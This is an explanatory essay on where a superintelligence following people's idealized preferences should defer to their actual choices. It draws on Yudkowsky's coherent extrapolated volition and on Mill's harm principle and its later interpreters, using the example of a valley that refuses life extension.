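# Spillovers and the harm principle in setting zones where people's actual preferences rule

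## Actual wishes, idealized wishes and the need for a line

Some proposals for advanced AI would have a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task, act on what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. A person's actual preferences are what they want now, with their present beliefs and character. Their idealized preferences are what they would want with better information, more reflection, or a character closer to the one they wish to have. Where the two differ, a superintelligence that follows idealized preferences (idealized rule, for short) will do things that people have not asked for and may object to.

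One way to limit rule by idealized preferences is to set a protected zone, a set of choices in which people's actual preferences prevail even where their idealized ones differ. The obvious candidates are choices that concern only the chooser. Moral philosophers have long asked which choices those are, and economists have worked on parts of the question under other names.

### Fred and the two boxes

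Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an early proposal for what a superintelligence should do, illustrates the difference between actual and idealized wishes with a man called Fred. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

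The helper can respond to Fred's request in several very different ways. Telling Fred where the diamond is, or opening both boxes so that he can look, changes his actual preference to match his idealized one. Quietly moving the diamond into box A satisfies both the request and the wish behind it, but involves a small deception. Handing him box B, or burning box A, overrules a request that Fred still stands by, and a protected zone rules this out. If Fred hears the advice and still wants box A, he gets it even though it is empty.

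Missing facts are the easy case. In another of Yudkowsky's examples Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. A look inside Fred's mind shows that the real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred in him he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition, his word for the idealized preference, does not include killing Steve. Fred learns no new fact about the world here. The idealization works on his character, guided by his own wishes about what that character should be. (No protected zone would cover the murder anyway, since Steve is on the receiving end.)

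### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal applies this to everyone at once. The coherent extrapolated volition of humankind, or CEV, is what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. The superintelligence acts only where these extrapolated wishes converge and support one another. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this differs from a majority vote. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, gives an example in which the AI prevents people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes would oppose it, but leaves pizza toppings alone, because people would probably still disagree about them.

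In the pizza case, people's choices are protected only because extrapolated humanity disagrees about toppings. If it converged on one, nothing in the definition would hold the AI back, whereas a protected zone would hold even then. Christian Rovner, one of Yudkowsky's early readers, wanted something like such a zone. Yudkowsky asked him whether he would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves." Yudkowsky declined to write this in, preferring a collective starting point that could grant such rights later.

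How far an idealized preference lies from the actual one matters, and Yudkowsky offered a rough scale for this, which he called distance. The person's actual decision is the zero point. A wish is at short distance if the person would readily accept it once somebody explained it, like Fred's wish for box B. A wish is at medium distance if the person would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in hindsight, and Yudkowsky puts Fred's wish not to kill Steve here. A wish at long distance is so incomprehensible to the present person that it would not even offend him.

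Spread and muddle are measured alongside distance. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, and muddle is how much it contradicts itself. For example, someone has a muddled wish when they would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they did not.

Yudkowsky thought that as our future selves become more remote, their "do this" should lose weight much faster than their "don't do that". If remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could follow, that would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. He soon made these rules optional for a first version. The asymmetry protects people from their future selves' strange enthusiasms. It does much less for anyone whose actual preference looks like an irreversible mistake, because future selves would warn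 against such a preference.

Consider an imaginary valley of 10,000 people who refuse life extension and AI advice and want to go on living as they do. Suppose the superintelligence works out that most of them would want the treatment if they were fully informed. Some fear a side effect that does not exist, and an hour's conversation would change their minds if they were willing to have it. Others refuse because of their whole view of what a life is, which only years of study would change. Rule by idealized wishes would overrule both groups, provided those wishes were strong and settled enough to act on. A protected zone would let both groups refuse, and some people would then die because of a factual error. Any argument for a zone has to be strong enough to justify allowing those deaths.

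### Why anyone would want a protected zone

One argument is that idealized preferences can be alien to the person who supposedly has them. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that many people would see their idealized self as "an undesirably alien creature". In its example, someone buying a birthday present for his partner might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection he could no longer justify putting his partner's interests above a stranger's, and would spend the money differently. Few people would take that as a reason to skip the present. Explaining the idealized self's reasoning may not help, and the essay compares this to persuading a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters.

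Philosophers who define a person's good by idealized preferences know this problem well. Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if that good might fail to engage the person at all, a line Fanciullo takes as his starting point in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*. To avoid this, as *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains, Railton imagines A+, a version of the person A who has full knowledge of A's circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place, rather than what A+ wants for himself. An all-knowing version of a valley farmer might want to spend her days on mathematics, but if asked what she would want as the farmer, she might say a better plough.

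This helps, though the advice still comes from someone very unlike the farmer. A reader's comment on the Arbital page recalls David Sobel's objection that an adviser so far above the person might judge the ordinary life too poor to be worth continuing, and recommend death. The comment proposes limiting the idealized self to knowledge and skills the person could have gained with enough time. In Yudkowsky's terms, this limit reduces the distance between the person and the idealized self, but it also gives up some of what idealization was meant to achieve.

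The other argument for a zone is that someone else works out what a person's idealized preferences are. A machine has to construct them by a method that people chose, and Yudkowsky remarked that calling a process volition-extrapolating does not make it so, since one could replace Fred with a potted plant and decode its waving leaves. Even a competent method depends on choices that people outside the valley would make. Forethought lists some of these choices: how to resolve contradictions among a person's wishes, how much weight to give first intuitions relative to simplicity, and how far the process may move from its starting point. Different choices produce different idealized selves.

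Yudkowsky thought that in dealings between humans, Fred's disagreement is final once he has heard the argument, and that no one should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky's reasons were that people extrapolate each other's volition badly and have an evolved tendency to meddle. He added that different precautions apply to machines. A superintelligence might well extrapolate accurately and need not share the human tendency to meddle, so these reasons are much weaker in its case.

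Isaiah Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture he first gave in 1958, gives a reason that does not depend on accuracy. Berlin allowed that it can be right to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they knew better. He attacked the further claim that because X would choose something if he were wiser, X has in fact chosen it, so nobody is coercing him. Berlin called this a "monstrous impersonation". A ruler who accepts this claim can ignore what people say they want, in the name of their "real" selves.

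Yudkowsky takes a small version of the same step. He writes that the Fred who knows about the diamond is so close to today's Fred that we skip the extrapolation and simply say that Fred wants box B. This shorthand is harmless when the two are that close, but when the extrapolated person is very different from the actual one, it credits the actual person with a wish he could not understand. Berlin's argument means that whoever overrules the valley has to defend doing so as coercion and cannot cite the valley's consent, though it does not prove that overruling the valley would be wrong.

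### Why the zone needs an edge

What people do inside a protected zone can reach people outside it. Berlin, who also wanted an area of life free from interference, conceded that nobody's activity is so private that it never gets in anyone's way. A spillover is an effect of a choice on people who did not make it or agree to it; economists call it an externality. The valley produces several:

- It heats its houses with wood, upwind of a town, and the smoke drifts over.
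- It holds land that other people want.
- It raises children, who did not choose the valley and for whom their parents refuse life extension.
- It offends some outsiders, who find it hard to bear that people are dying when they need not.
- It has a claim to a share of the resources in space, like everyone else, and no plans to use them.

Outsiders' preferences can also affect the valley. As another comment on the Arbital page notes, many people have preferences about the world as well as about their own lives. Some of those preferences will be about the valley. One response, proposed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, is to give each individual meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. This is weaker than the protected zone, which gives people the final say.

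The best-known attempt to draw the line is the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill stated in *On Liberty* (1859) as a limit on both law and public opinion. Under it, society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others, and his own good is not a sufficient reason. Others may argue or plead with him, but they may not compel him because they think it wise. A defender of rule by idealized wishes could answer that the wiser opinion is the one the man himself would hold if his judgment were improved. Berlin's objection to impersonation is a reply to this argument.

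The harm principle leaves open which effects on others amount to harm, and a superintelligence would need something more definite to act on. Call it a boundary rule. As a procedure it has three steps:

1. Take a choice and list its effects: whom they reach, by what route, how badly, and compared with what alternative.
2. Discard the effects that do not count.
3. Return one of three answers. If no effects on others remain, the chooser decides. If some remain and the people they reach can come to terms with the chooser, the parties bargain. If those people are too many or too scattered to bargain, or cannot speak for themselves, a wider body decides.

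Most of the disagreement is about the second step. Suppose a man in the valley refuses treatment and dies at eighty. His sister in the town grieves, a stranger who reads about it is appalled, and the clinic loses a customer. If none of these effects counts, the decision was his alone. If grief counts, the same choice is one he should have bargained over with his sister, and almost nobody's death is a private matter. If the stranger's dismay also counts, so does that of everyone who shares it, and the decision passes to a wider body. Woodsmoke is easier at this step because hardly anyone would deny that coughing counts. The dispute there is over whether the valley and the town can strike a deal and who has to pay whom.

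The three answers also differ in whose preferences prevail. When the chooser decides, the chooser's actual preferences do. In a bargain, both sides' actual preferences do. When a wider body decides, and that body is a superintelligence acting on what everyone would want if wiser, idealized preferences prevail, including the ones it has computed for the valley. Someone could therefore overrule the valley without challenging the protected zone itself, by finding an effect on outsiders that counts and that reaches too many people for a bargain.

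## Mill's line between conduct that concerns oneself and conduct that concerns others

The harm principle allows power over a person only to prevent harm to others. In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill described the area it protects as everything in a person's life that affects only himself, or that affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". He qualified "only" to mean "directly, and in the first instance", because whatever affects a man may affect others through him. Mill called conduct in this area self-regarding, and his commentators call the rest other-regarding.

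The area Mill protects includes thought and feeling, tastes and plans of life, and joining with others for purposes that harm nobody. He excluded children and whole societies that he considered "backward", where he thought a despot could rule for the people's improvement. His condition for protection is only that people can improve through free discussion, so the exception doesn't cover all of humanity just because everyone is like a child next to a superintelligence. The philosopher C. L. Ten points out in *Mill on Liberty* (1980) that this condition tests whether people are capable of such improvement, not whether they are willing, and that Mill set a low standard. The valley's farmers therefore meet the condition even if they refuse to listen.

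Mill's principle protects the valley's refusal of the treatment, but gives the valley no clear right to avoid hearing the case for the treatment. Mill allowed others to press their advice on someone who does not want it, as long as that person remains the final judge.

In one situation Mill let an informed wish override an actual choice. An officer sees a man about to cross a bridge that is certain to collapse, and has no time to warn him. Mill argued that the officer may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what one desires and the man "does not desire to fall into the river". The case of Fred and box B has the same structure. If there is only a danger of collapse, the officer should warn the man and then let him cross, unless he is a child or in no state to think. A valley farmer who fears a side effect that does not exist can be told so at any time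 over several decades, so on Mill's terms the superintelligence may tell him he is wrong but must then leave him alone.

### The objection that nobody is isolated

Mill himself stated the main objection to his distinction in his fourth chapter. "No person is an entirely isolated being", and nobody can do himself serious or lasting harm without also harming those close to him, and often people far beyond. A man who ruins his property hurts everyone who drew support from it. If he ruins his health, he lets down his dependants, fails in what he owes others, and may become a burden on them. Even where he does no direct harm, his example may lead others astray. By this reasoning, someone in the valley who dies at eighty, when he could have lived for centuries, deprives his sister and his neighbours of whatever he would have done for them.

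The lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen pressed the objection much harder in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). He thought the distinction between acts that regard oneself and acts that regard others had no foundation, because every act does or may regard both. He compared it to separating acts that happen in time from acts that happen in space.

Stephen also denied that preventing harm is the only proper purpose of punishment. He described criminal law as partly "a persecution of the grosser forms of vice", citing how judges pass sentence. In his example, an ignorant man gives in to strong temptation under the influence of a man of rank, who was hardly tempted at all. Any English judge who distinguished between them would give the ignorant man the lighter sentence. If deterrence were the only aim, the ignorant man should get the heavier sentence, since a stronger temptation needs a stronger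 threat. This is good evidence that judges consider wickedness when they decide how severely to punish a crime, but much weaker evidence that wickedness alone justifies punishing something that harms nobody. Stephen added that English law did punish some acts merely for being grossly immoral, but Mill was disputing whether it should.

Henry Sidgwick, in his *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, found much wilful paradox in the book but thought Stephen had made the right arguments against Mill. Both Mill and Sidgwick were utilitarians, who judge conduct by its effects on happiness, but Sidgwick thought this method could not support absolute practical rules of the kind Mill wanted.

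### Mill's reply

Mill conceded that the harm a person does to himself may seriously affect those near him, through their sympathies and their interests, and may affect society at large to a lesser degree. He argued that most of these effects still leave the conduct protected from interference, and he gave tests for those that do not.

One test is whether the person violates "a distinct and assignable obligation", meaning a specific duty to a particular person. A man who drinks or spends until he cannot pay his creditors or support his children has violated such a duty, and Mill thought society might justly punish him for the breach, but not for the extravagance. He would be just as guilty if he had put his family's money into the most prudent investment. Mill's example is George Barnwell, the apprentice in an eighteenth-century play who murdered his uncle to get money for his mistress. Mill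 says Barnwell would also have been hanged if he had done it to set himself up in business.

The duty can also be to the public. Mill would punish nobody simply for being drunk, but he would punish a soldier or policeman who was drunk on duty. A policeman on duty has undertaken to protect people, and getting drunk makes him unable to do it. Society has no grounds to interfere if he drinks the same amount off duty.

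Mill then widened the test to any case of "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual or to the public. Such cases fall under morality or law rather than liberty. The wider test covers harm between strangers who have no contract or family tie, including the valley's smoke.

The remaining conduct breaches no specific duty to the public and perceptibly hurts no identifiable person except the agent. Mill called the injury that such conduct does to society "constructive". He did not claim that it was zero, but he thought society could bear it for the sake of freedom. If adults were to be punished for neglecting themselves, he would rather it were done openly for their own good than under the pretence that they were depriving society of services it had no right to demand. Someone who wanted to force life extension on the valley because its people could be useful for another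 three centuries would be making the same pretence.

To the objection that self-harming conduct sets a bad example, Mill answered that if the conduct does the agent great harm, onlookers see the harm too. A visitor who watches a man in the valley die of a curable illness is at least as likely to see a doctor as to copy him.

Grief fits poorly into Mill's distinction. Mill says that a man whose bad habits grieve his family deserves reproach for unkindness, and would deserve it equally if the habits were not bad in themselves but still pained the people he lives with. The harm principle limits the pressure of opinion as well as law, so this allows some of the pressure that the principle would otherwise rule out. Mill exempts anyone acting from "allowable self-preference", which presumably covers a decision about one's own body, but he does not say how far the exemption extends.

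### Harm permits interference without requiring it, and what consent does

Mill wrote that once conduct damages the interests of others, society has jurisdiction over it, and the question whether interference would promote the general welfare "becomes open to discussion". Society may still have good reason to hold back, because the person may behave better when left to his own discretion, or because trying to control him may produce greater evils than it prevents. Mill thought, for instance, that society should usually allow losses from fair competition. So the town has grounds to complain about the smoke, but the complaint might still fail, for example if stopping the smoke meant putting an inspector in every kitchen in the valley.

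Consent comes before any weighing. If the only people who breathe the smoke are adult guests who chose to sit by the fire, their coughing does not make the fire other-regarding. Mill requires consent to be free, voluntary and undeceived, so a guest whose host lied about what was burning has not consented, and neither has one who could not leave. He also meant consent that people actually give. The superintelligence might work out that the townspeople would put up with the smoke if they were wiser, but that would not give it their consent, for the same reason that it could not claim the valley's consent to life extension. A rule that relies on actual consent therefore also protects the town from rule by idealized preferences.

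### Four accounts of harm

Mill never defined harm, and the tests in his reply leave much unsettled. The four accounts below are attempts to fill these gaps. All face John Gray's objection that people with different moral outlooks will disagree about what harm is.

J. C. Rees argued in 1960 that Mill cared about effects on people's interests, not effects of any kind. The Victorian Web's *The Traditional Interpretation*, which reproduces a chapter of Ten's book, sets out the argument. Whether an act affects someone is a matter of fact, and almost anything can affect an unusually sensitive person. Whether it affects his interests depends partly on standards about which effects are important, and these exclude effects due only to someone's peculiar tastes. But Rees also said that interests "depend for their existence on social recognition". Richard Wollheim objected that this makes the principle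 conservative, since liberty can grow only after social norms have changed, and relativistic, since its content varies between societies. It also gives the majority control over a principle that Mill designed to protect people from the majority. Ted Honderich tried to repair this by asking what people's interests ought to be, judged by utility. Ten replies that someone who can make that judgment could apply utility directly and would not need the liberty principle.

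Ten himself holds that the line separates reasons for interfering, and that Mill did not need to separate acts. Harm to others always counts as a reason, but it never counts that the conduct is bad for the agent, or that other people dislike it or think it wrong. In a later chapter, which The Victorian Web carries as *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, Ten bases harm on breaches of the rules that any society needs in order to survive, such as rules against violence and theft and rules that make promises binding. Because a society could survive under many different sets of property rules, he adds that the existing rules can also harm people if better ones are available.

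This account answers Stephen's objection well, because even if every act affects other people, reasons for interfering can still be sorted into those based on harm and those that are not. Lord Devlin, a judge who defended laws against private immorality, asked what a society would be like if half the population got drunk every night. Ten can answer that if mass drunkenness did real harm, the harm would be a reason to act, but disgust at drunkards would add nothing to it. The drawback is that the account gives the valley no list of things it may do whatever happens outside. It limits the arguments for interfering rather than protecting particular choices, so a body that wants to change the valley need only find a strong enough harm-based reason. That limit still has some force, since the body must show the alleged harm with evidence and cannot use disapproval to make up for weak evidence.

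Riley (2024), in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, again applies the distinction to acts. Conduct is self-regarding if it does not directly harm others without their consent. Harm means perceptible damage, which excludes dislike and disapproval. On Riley's account, the damage must also exist independently of any rights the majority has chosen to recognise. Otherwise a majority could give itself a right not to be upset and count every breach as harm. A person has absolute liberty in self-regarding conduct.

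Riley's explanation of why the right to liberty in self-regarding conduct is absolute matters for idealized rule. Mill wrote that the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can. Piers Norris Turner bases the absolute rule on this, arguing that authority should always go to whoever is most competent to decide. A superintelligence might be more competent, in which case Turner's argument would favour overruling the valley. Riley replies that Mill knew people choose foolishly and that others would sometimes choose better for them. Mill thought a person's own way of living best "because it is his own mode", and that reason holds however clever the adviser is. Riley grounds the right in the feeling of security that justice provides, which he ranks infinitely above any pleasure that could conflict with it. Many readers will find this infinite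 ranking harder to accept than the liberty it supports.

Riley's definition also depends heavily on the word "directly". Suppose the refuser's sister becomes seriously ill with grief. Any doctor could perceive the damage, and she did not consent to it. Riley would have to call it indirect, because it reached her through her attachment to her brother. That may be the right answer, but it is hard to say what makes an effect indirect without first deciding which effects ought to count.

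In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg was mainly developing a principle for criminal law, not interpreting Mill. For him, one person harms another if he sets back the other's interests and also wrongs him by violating his rights. A runner who loses a fair race has not been harmed, because nobody violated his rights. Someone who trespasses across a field without leaving a trace does not harm the owner, because the trespass does not set back the owner's interests. Passing hurts and annoyances count as harms only if they damage some lasting interest.

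*J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, a reply to the philosopher Mark Tunick, criticises a similar definition as a reading of Mill, pointing out that Mill thought a person could hurt others without violating their rights and be justly punished for it by public opinion. This objection matters little to Feinberg, who was defending his own principle. But nobody can apply his definition without already knowing what rights people have. If the valley and the town disagree about whether there is a right to clean air, a rule to "prevent harm" cannot settle the matter, because whether there is any harm depends on whether that right exists.

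### The valley's refusal and the valley's smoke

The table applies Mill's tests and the four later accounts to a man who refuses life extension and dies at eighty and to the wood fires whose smoke drifts over the town.

| Account | Refusing life extension | Burning wood |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | Protected, though society may hold him to a specific duty, such as a debt | Open to interference, because the town suffers definite damage |
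| Rees | Protected as long as custom gives relatives no claim to his longer life | Open to interference if accepted standards make clean air an interest |
| Ten | His own good and others' disapproval are not reasons to interfere; an unmet duty is | Coughing is a reason; contempt for open fires adds nothing |
| Riley | Absolutely protected, unless it directly damages someone who has not consented | Open to interference once the smoke does perceptible damage |
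| Feinberg | No harm, because his sister suffers a loss but no wrong | Harm only if the town has a right against the smoke |

In the ordinary case, every account leaves the man free to refuse life extension, but the accounts differ on what could change that. Suppose the town has had life extension for three generations, and people there expect their brothers and sisters to live for centuries. On Rees's account, the sister may by then have a recognised interest in her brother's survival, even though he has done only what his grandfather did. On Riley's account, a change in expectations makes no difference.

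A debt has a different effect. Suppose he borrowed money on a two-hundred-year repayment plan and then decided against the treatment. Mill would let the creditors pursue him, and so would the others, since a broken contract is a loss and a wrong as well as a breach of duty. But Mill would require him only to repay the money, not to live the two hundred years, and if he pays early or leaves enough in his will, the creditors have no complaint. Anyone who wants to overrule the valley could still establish a general duty to remain alive and useful, and then treat each refusal as a breach. Mill's remark about services that society has no right to exact is directed against this move, as is Riley's condition that the damage exist independently of the rights a majority creates.

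The accounts disagree more about the smoke, even though it looked like the easy case. They agree if the smoke is thick enough to make people ill and everyone accepts that the town is entitled to clean air. They disagree if it is so thin that the townspeople only smell it. Riley would count their complaint as dislike. Rees would look to prevailing standards, but people in the valley regard woodsmoke as a normal part of winter while the townspeople regard it as pollution, and his account leaves open which society's standards apply when an effect crosses between them. Feinberg would have to know who holds the right, which is far from obvious if people in the valley were burning wood for two centuries before anyone built the town.

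### Restricting harmless conduct to prevent harm

All of this has assumed that the conduct itself does the harm, but sometimes interfering with harmless conduct would prevent harm that comes from elsewhere. Mill thought that society could compel people to give evidence in court, to bear a fair share of the common defence, and to save a life. He argued that inaction can cause evil as well as action, though he wanted more caution in compelling people who have merely failed to act. D. G. Brown objected that if someone pushes a man into a river and a bystander does nothing, the bystander may be to blame but has not caused the drowning.

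Readers of Mill interpret the harm principle in two ways. Brown and Tunick hold the harm-causation reading, on which society may interfere only with conduct that causes harm. David Lyons proposed the general-prevention reading, on which society may interfere with any conduct if doing so prevents harm. The general-prevention reading easily explains the duty to rescue, but it allows interference in far more of life.

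Tunick argues that Mill allowed interference only with the immediate cause of a harm. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* tests this against the evidence Mill gave in 1870 to a royal commission on laws that controlled prostitutes in order to limit disease. Mill objected to singling out the women, because their clients infected wives and others who had not consented. But he did not rule out examining the women, and said that if one sex had to be examined, both should be. He also wanted the law to be stricter with people who buy stolen goods, although they do not do the stealing. Both views count against Tunick's reading. They do not show that Mill would allow interference with conduct that plays no part in causing a harm, because prostitutes and buyers of stolen goods still contribute to it.

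General prevention also seems to threaten the line itself. H. J. McCloskey imagined a man who lets someone drown because the fish are biting well. Fishing is clearly self-regarding, yet the principle would now permit interference with it. C. L. Ten answers that making the man put down his rod interrupts his fishing to save the drowning person, but does not prohibit fishing or support anyone who disapproves of it.

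There must be some limit on what people can be made to do for others. John Harris described a survival lottery, in which a person chosen at random is killed so that his organs can save two or more patients. If the only aim were to prevent as much harm as possible, the lottery might be justified. Ten notes that in Mill's examples the harm prevented is always grave, the burden on the rescuer is small, and the rescuer can then return to his own life. He tentatively infers that Mill would not demand a sacrifice greater than the harm each beneficiary is spared.

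Suppose doctors in the town could cure a fatal disease with blood from people who have never had life extension, and almost all such people live in the valley. Refusing to give blood causes nobody's illness, so the harm-causation reading protects the refusal, unless the valley has a duty to help. On the general-prevention reading, society could compel the donation, and Ten's limit would allow it, because the donor loses a few minutes and some blood. Now suppose one of the valley's doctors refuses life extension, and with the treatment she would save hundreds of lives over the next two centuries. Her refusal doesn't cause the deaths she could have prevented either. General prevention without a limit could still justify treating her by force. With Ten's limit, the case for force is much weaker, because the treatment would permanently replace the life she chose.

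## Offence and wishes about how other people live

A stranger in a distant city reads that a man in the valley refused life extension and died at eighty, and she is upset for days. His choice had a spillover in the ordinary sense of the word, and such effects can be large. Robert Paul Wolff, one of the critics Ten discusses, wrote that the mere presence of a Catholic in the community may hurt a devout Calvinist as much as a blow to the face. If a boundary rule counts this kind of pain, it gives outsiders a say over any way of life that enough people hate.

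### Mill on distaste and avoidance

Mill accepted that such feelings are sincere. He imagined a country whose Muslim majority bans pork because eating it revolts them and they believe God forbids it. A critic can't call the ban religious persecution, since no religion requires anyone to eat pork. Mill thought the only sound objection was that the public has no business interfering with people's personal tastes. Anyone who rejects that objection has no principled complaint against the Spain of Mill's day, which allowed only Catholic worship in public.

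A bigot accused of ignoring other people's religious feelings may reply that they ignore his, by continuing to worship as they do. Mill answered that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and someone else's offence at it, any more than between an owner's wish to keep his purse and a thief's wish to take it. Even if the thief wants the purse more than the owner does, he has no claim to it because it is not his. So the argument will persuade only someone who already accepts that people own their opinions and habits in roughly the way they own purses.

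Mill supports that premise mostly by warning about the alternative. A temperance society of his time claimed that the sale of alcohol invaded its members' "social rights". Mill took this to mean that each person has a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they should, which would leave no freedom except perhaps the freedom to hold opinions in secret.

Mill allowed offended people to act on their feelings. They may avoid a person they dislike, though without making a show of it. They may also warn others about him and favour other people over him when doing optional favours. Mill admitted that a person may suffer severely in this way for faults that concern only himself. He accepted this only if the suffering follows naturally from other people's use of their own freedom and nobody inflicts it as a punishment.

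Avoidance can coerce when enough people practise it. One shopkeeper in the town who won't serve valley people is a nuisance, but if every shopkeeper refuses and there is no other town, the valley can't buy salt or tools, and its people may have to give up their way of life even though nobody intended it. Mill saw this danger for people with unpopular opinions, and thought that shutting them out of earning a living was as bad as imprisoning them. But his test depends on motive, so it rules out an organised boycott and permits an unorganised one with the same result. A better rule would guarantee access to necessities, whatever the motive for refusing service, and leave friendship and company to choice. That guarantee would matter even more if a superintelligence supplied most of what people need, because the valley would have nobody else to buy from.

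### Whether distress is a small harm or none

In the chapter on harm on The Victorian Web, Ten argues that Mill considered distress at how other people live to be no harm at all, rather than a slight harm that the value of liberty always outweighs. If it were even a slight harm, the conduct that caused it would be other-regarding, and society could ask each time whether a ban would do more good than bad. Mill thought that question should never come up.

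The difference between the two views matters a great deal when outsiders far outnumber residents. Suppose 8 billion outsiders dislike the valley's way of life and its 10,000 people want to keep it. That is 800,000 outsiders for every resident. If society simply adds up feelings, the outsiders win when each of them minds the valley's way of life more than one 800,000th as much as each resident would mind losing it.

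A utilitarian seems bound to do this sum, since every pain counts as bad whatever its source. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, even counted the pleasure of watching an enemy suffer as good in itself, and Stephen drew on this when he defended the satisfaction people get from seeing criminals punished. The philosopher R. M. Hare accepted that even a fanatical Nazi's desire to be rid of the Jews ought to be satisfied if it really were stronger than all their desires to survive, though he thought no such fanatic could exist. Ten finds this reassuring about extermination but much less so about milder demands, such as deporting an unpopular minority or taking away some of its rights.

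Ten examines several attempts to solve this problem for utilitarians. Richard Wollheim argued that they must add up the pleasures and pains of an act as if nobody yet had moral views about it. Otherwise an act could become wrong merely because enough people felt strongly that it was. Ten replies that even if Wollheim is right about whether the act is wrong, a legislator faces a different question. Banning an act is a separate act with its own consequences, and people's distress at the original act already exists when the legislator considers the ban, so a utilitarian legislator has to count it.

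Rolf Sartorius argued instead that if interference with self-regarding conduct is usually a mistake, and officials can't reliably identify the exceptions, then an absolute rule against interfering may produce the most happiness. Ten's objection is that the case for such a rule still depends on how much distress there is, which varies from one society to another. Sartorius's argument seems fairly good as advice to human officials, given their record. But it relies on officials being unable to identify the exceptions, which a superintelligence might be able to do.

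### Feinberg's offence principle

On the other hand, Mill's position protects some offensive behaviour that seems a fair target for the law even though it harms nobody. Joel Feinberg asked readers to imagine a bus ride on which the other passengers do one revolting thing after another. The rider suffers no lasting damage, yet few people would say the law must not intervene. In *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, Feinberg (1988) therefore added an offence principle, under which preventing shock, disgust or revulsion is always a relevant reason for a legal prohibition.

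Feinberg limited the offence principle heavily because almost everything offends somebody. Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense Notes for April 5* list the limits. The behaviour must violate someone's rights and cause a state of mind that people universally dislike. The offence must be serious, and criminal penalties must be necessary, effective and about as light as a parking ticket. The legislator must then weigh the interests of both sides. The case for restricting the conduct is stronger the more intense and widespread the offence is. It is weaker if people can easily avoid the sight, if the conduct matters a lot to those who engage in it, or if they have nowhere else to do it.

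Suppose people in the valley burn their dead on open pyres. If they did this at noon in the town's main square, the townspeople could hardly avoid it, and the mourners could easily have held the funeral in the valley instead, so Feinberg's test would probably support a restriction. In the valley, a ridge hides the funeral from anyone who doesn't go looking, and the mourners have no better place for it. The only people still distressed are townspeople who know it is happening.

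Feinberg did not think this bare knowledge justified punishment. In a passage quoted by MIT OpenCourseWare (2023), he argued that anyone who wants to punish harmless conduct that nobody witnesses must appeal either to the offence principle or to legal moralism, the view that the law may punish conduct just for being immoral. The offence principle doesn't help, because the townspeople object that the pyres are wrong, not that the pyres wrong *them*. That leaves legal moralism, which Feinberg rejected. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had argued similarly in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) that if the law protected people from the distress of bare knowledge, they would be free to do only what nobody seriously objects to.

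Another reason for caution about offence of any kind is Simpson's (2018) argument, in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, that restricting offensive conduct can make offence more common by encouraging people to take it. A superintelligence that granted concessions in proportion to distress would give everyone a reason to become more easily distressed.

### Dworkin and the vote of sixty against forty

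In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one does or has oneself, from external preferences, about what other people do or have. He thought governments should base their decisions only on personal preferences and leave out external ones, whether or not they involve distress.

Suppose 100 people vote on whether to make life extension compulsory. Forty want to refuse it. The other 60 will take it anyway, and their own lives will be the same whichever side wins. If everyone votes only on their own life, the 40 vote against compulsion and the 60 abstain, so people remain free to refuse. But if the 60 also vote on their dislike of refusers, compulsion passes by 60 to 40.

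Dworkin called this a form of double counting. In his example, a community must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who don't swim support the pool because they approve of swimming and think the theatre immoral. Each swimmer then benefits from his own preference and also from that of someone who is pleased for him. Ten answers that these are two preferences belonging to two people, and each counts once. That seems right, and in the vote on life extension, too, each person cast only one ballot. A better complaint is that the 40 lost because of what others think of the way they live. Dworkin made this complaint too, basing it on a right to equal concern and respect. But as Ten says, the case for excluding external preferences then depends on that right, and consistency alone doesn't require a utilitarian to exclude them.

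In *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, Dworkin (1981) tried again to show an inconsistency. A Nazi wants Jews' preferences to count for less because they are Jews, while a utilitarian believes that everyone's preferences count equally. Dworkin argued that if she lets the Nazi's wish reduce what Jews get, she gives weight to a theory that is false according to her own. She could reply that she counts his wish only as a wish, which doesn't commit her to his theory. Dworkin has a stronger argument in what he called a right to moral independence, under which people should not lose liberties merely because others think their way of living ignoble or wrong. This right applies directly to the valley, though a utilitarian need not accept it.

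Leaving out external preferences also excludes kind ones. After Dworkin used the distinction between personal and external preferences in a *New York Review of Books* essay on affirmative action, a lawyer named Winger wrote in to object that any argument for welfare or charity must depend on external preferences. Dworkin has a fairly good answer, which is that the poor want food for themselves, and this personal preference counts in full without the sympathy of the rich.

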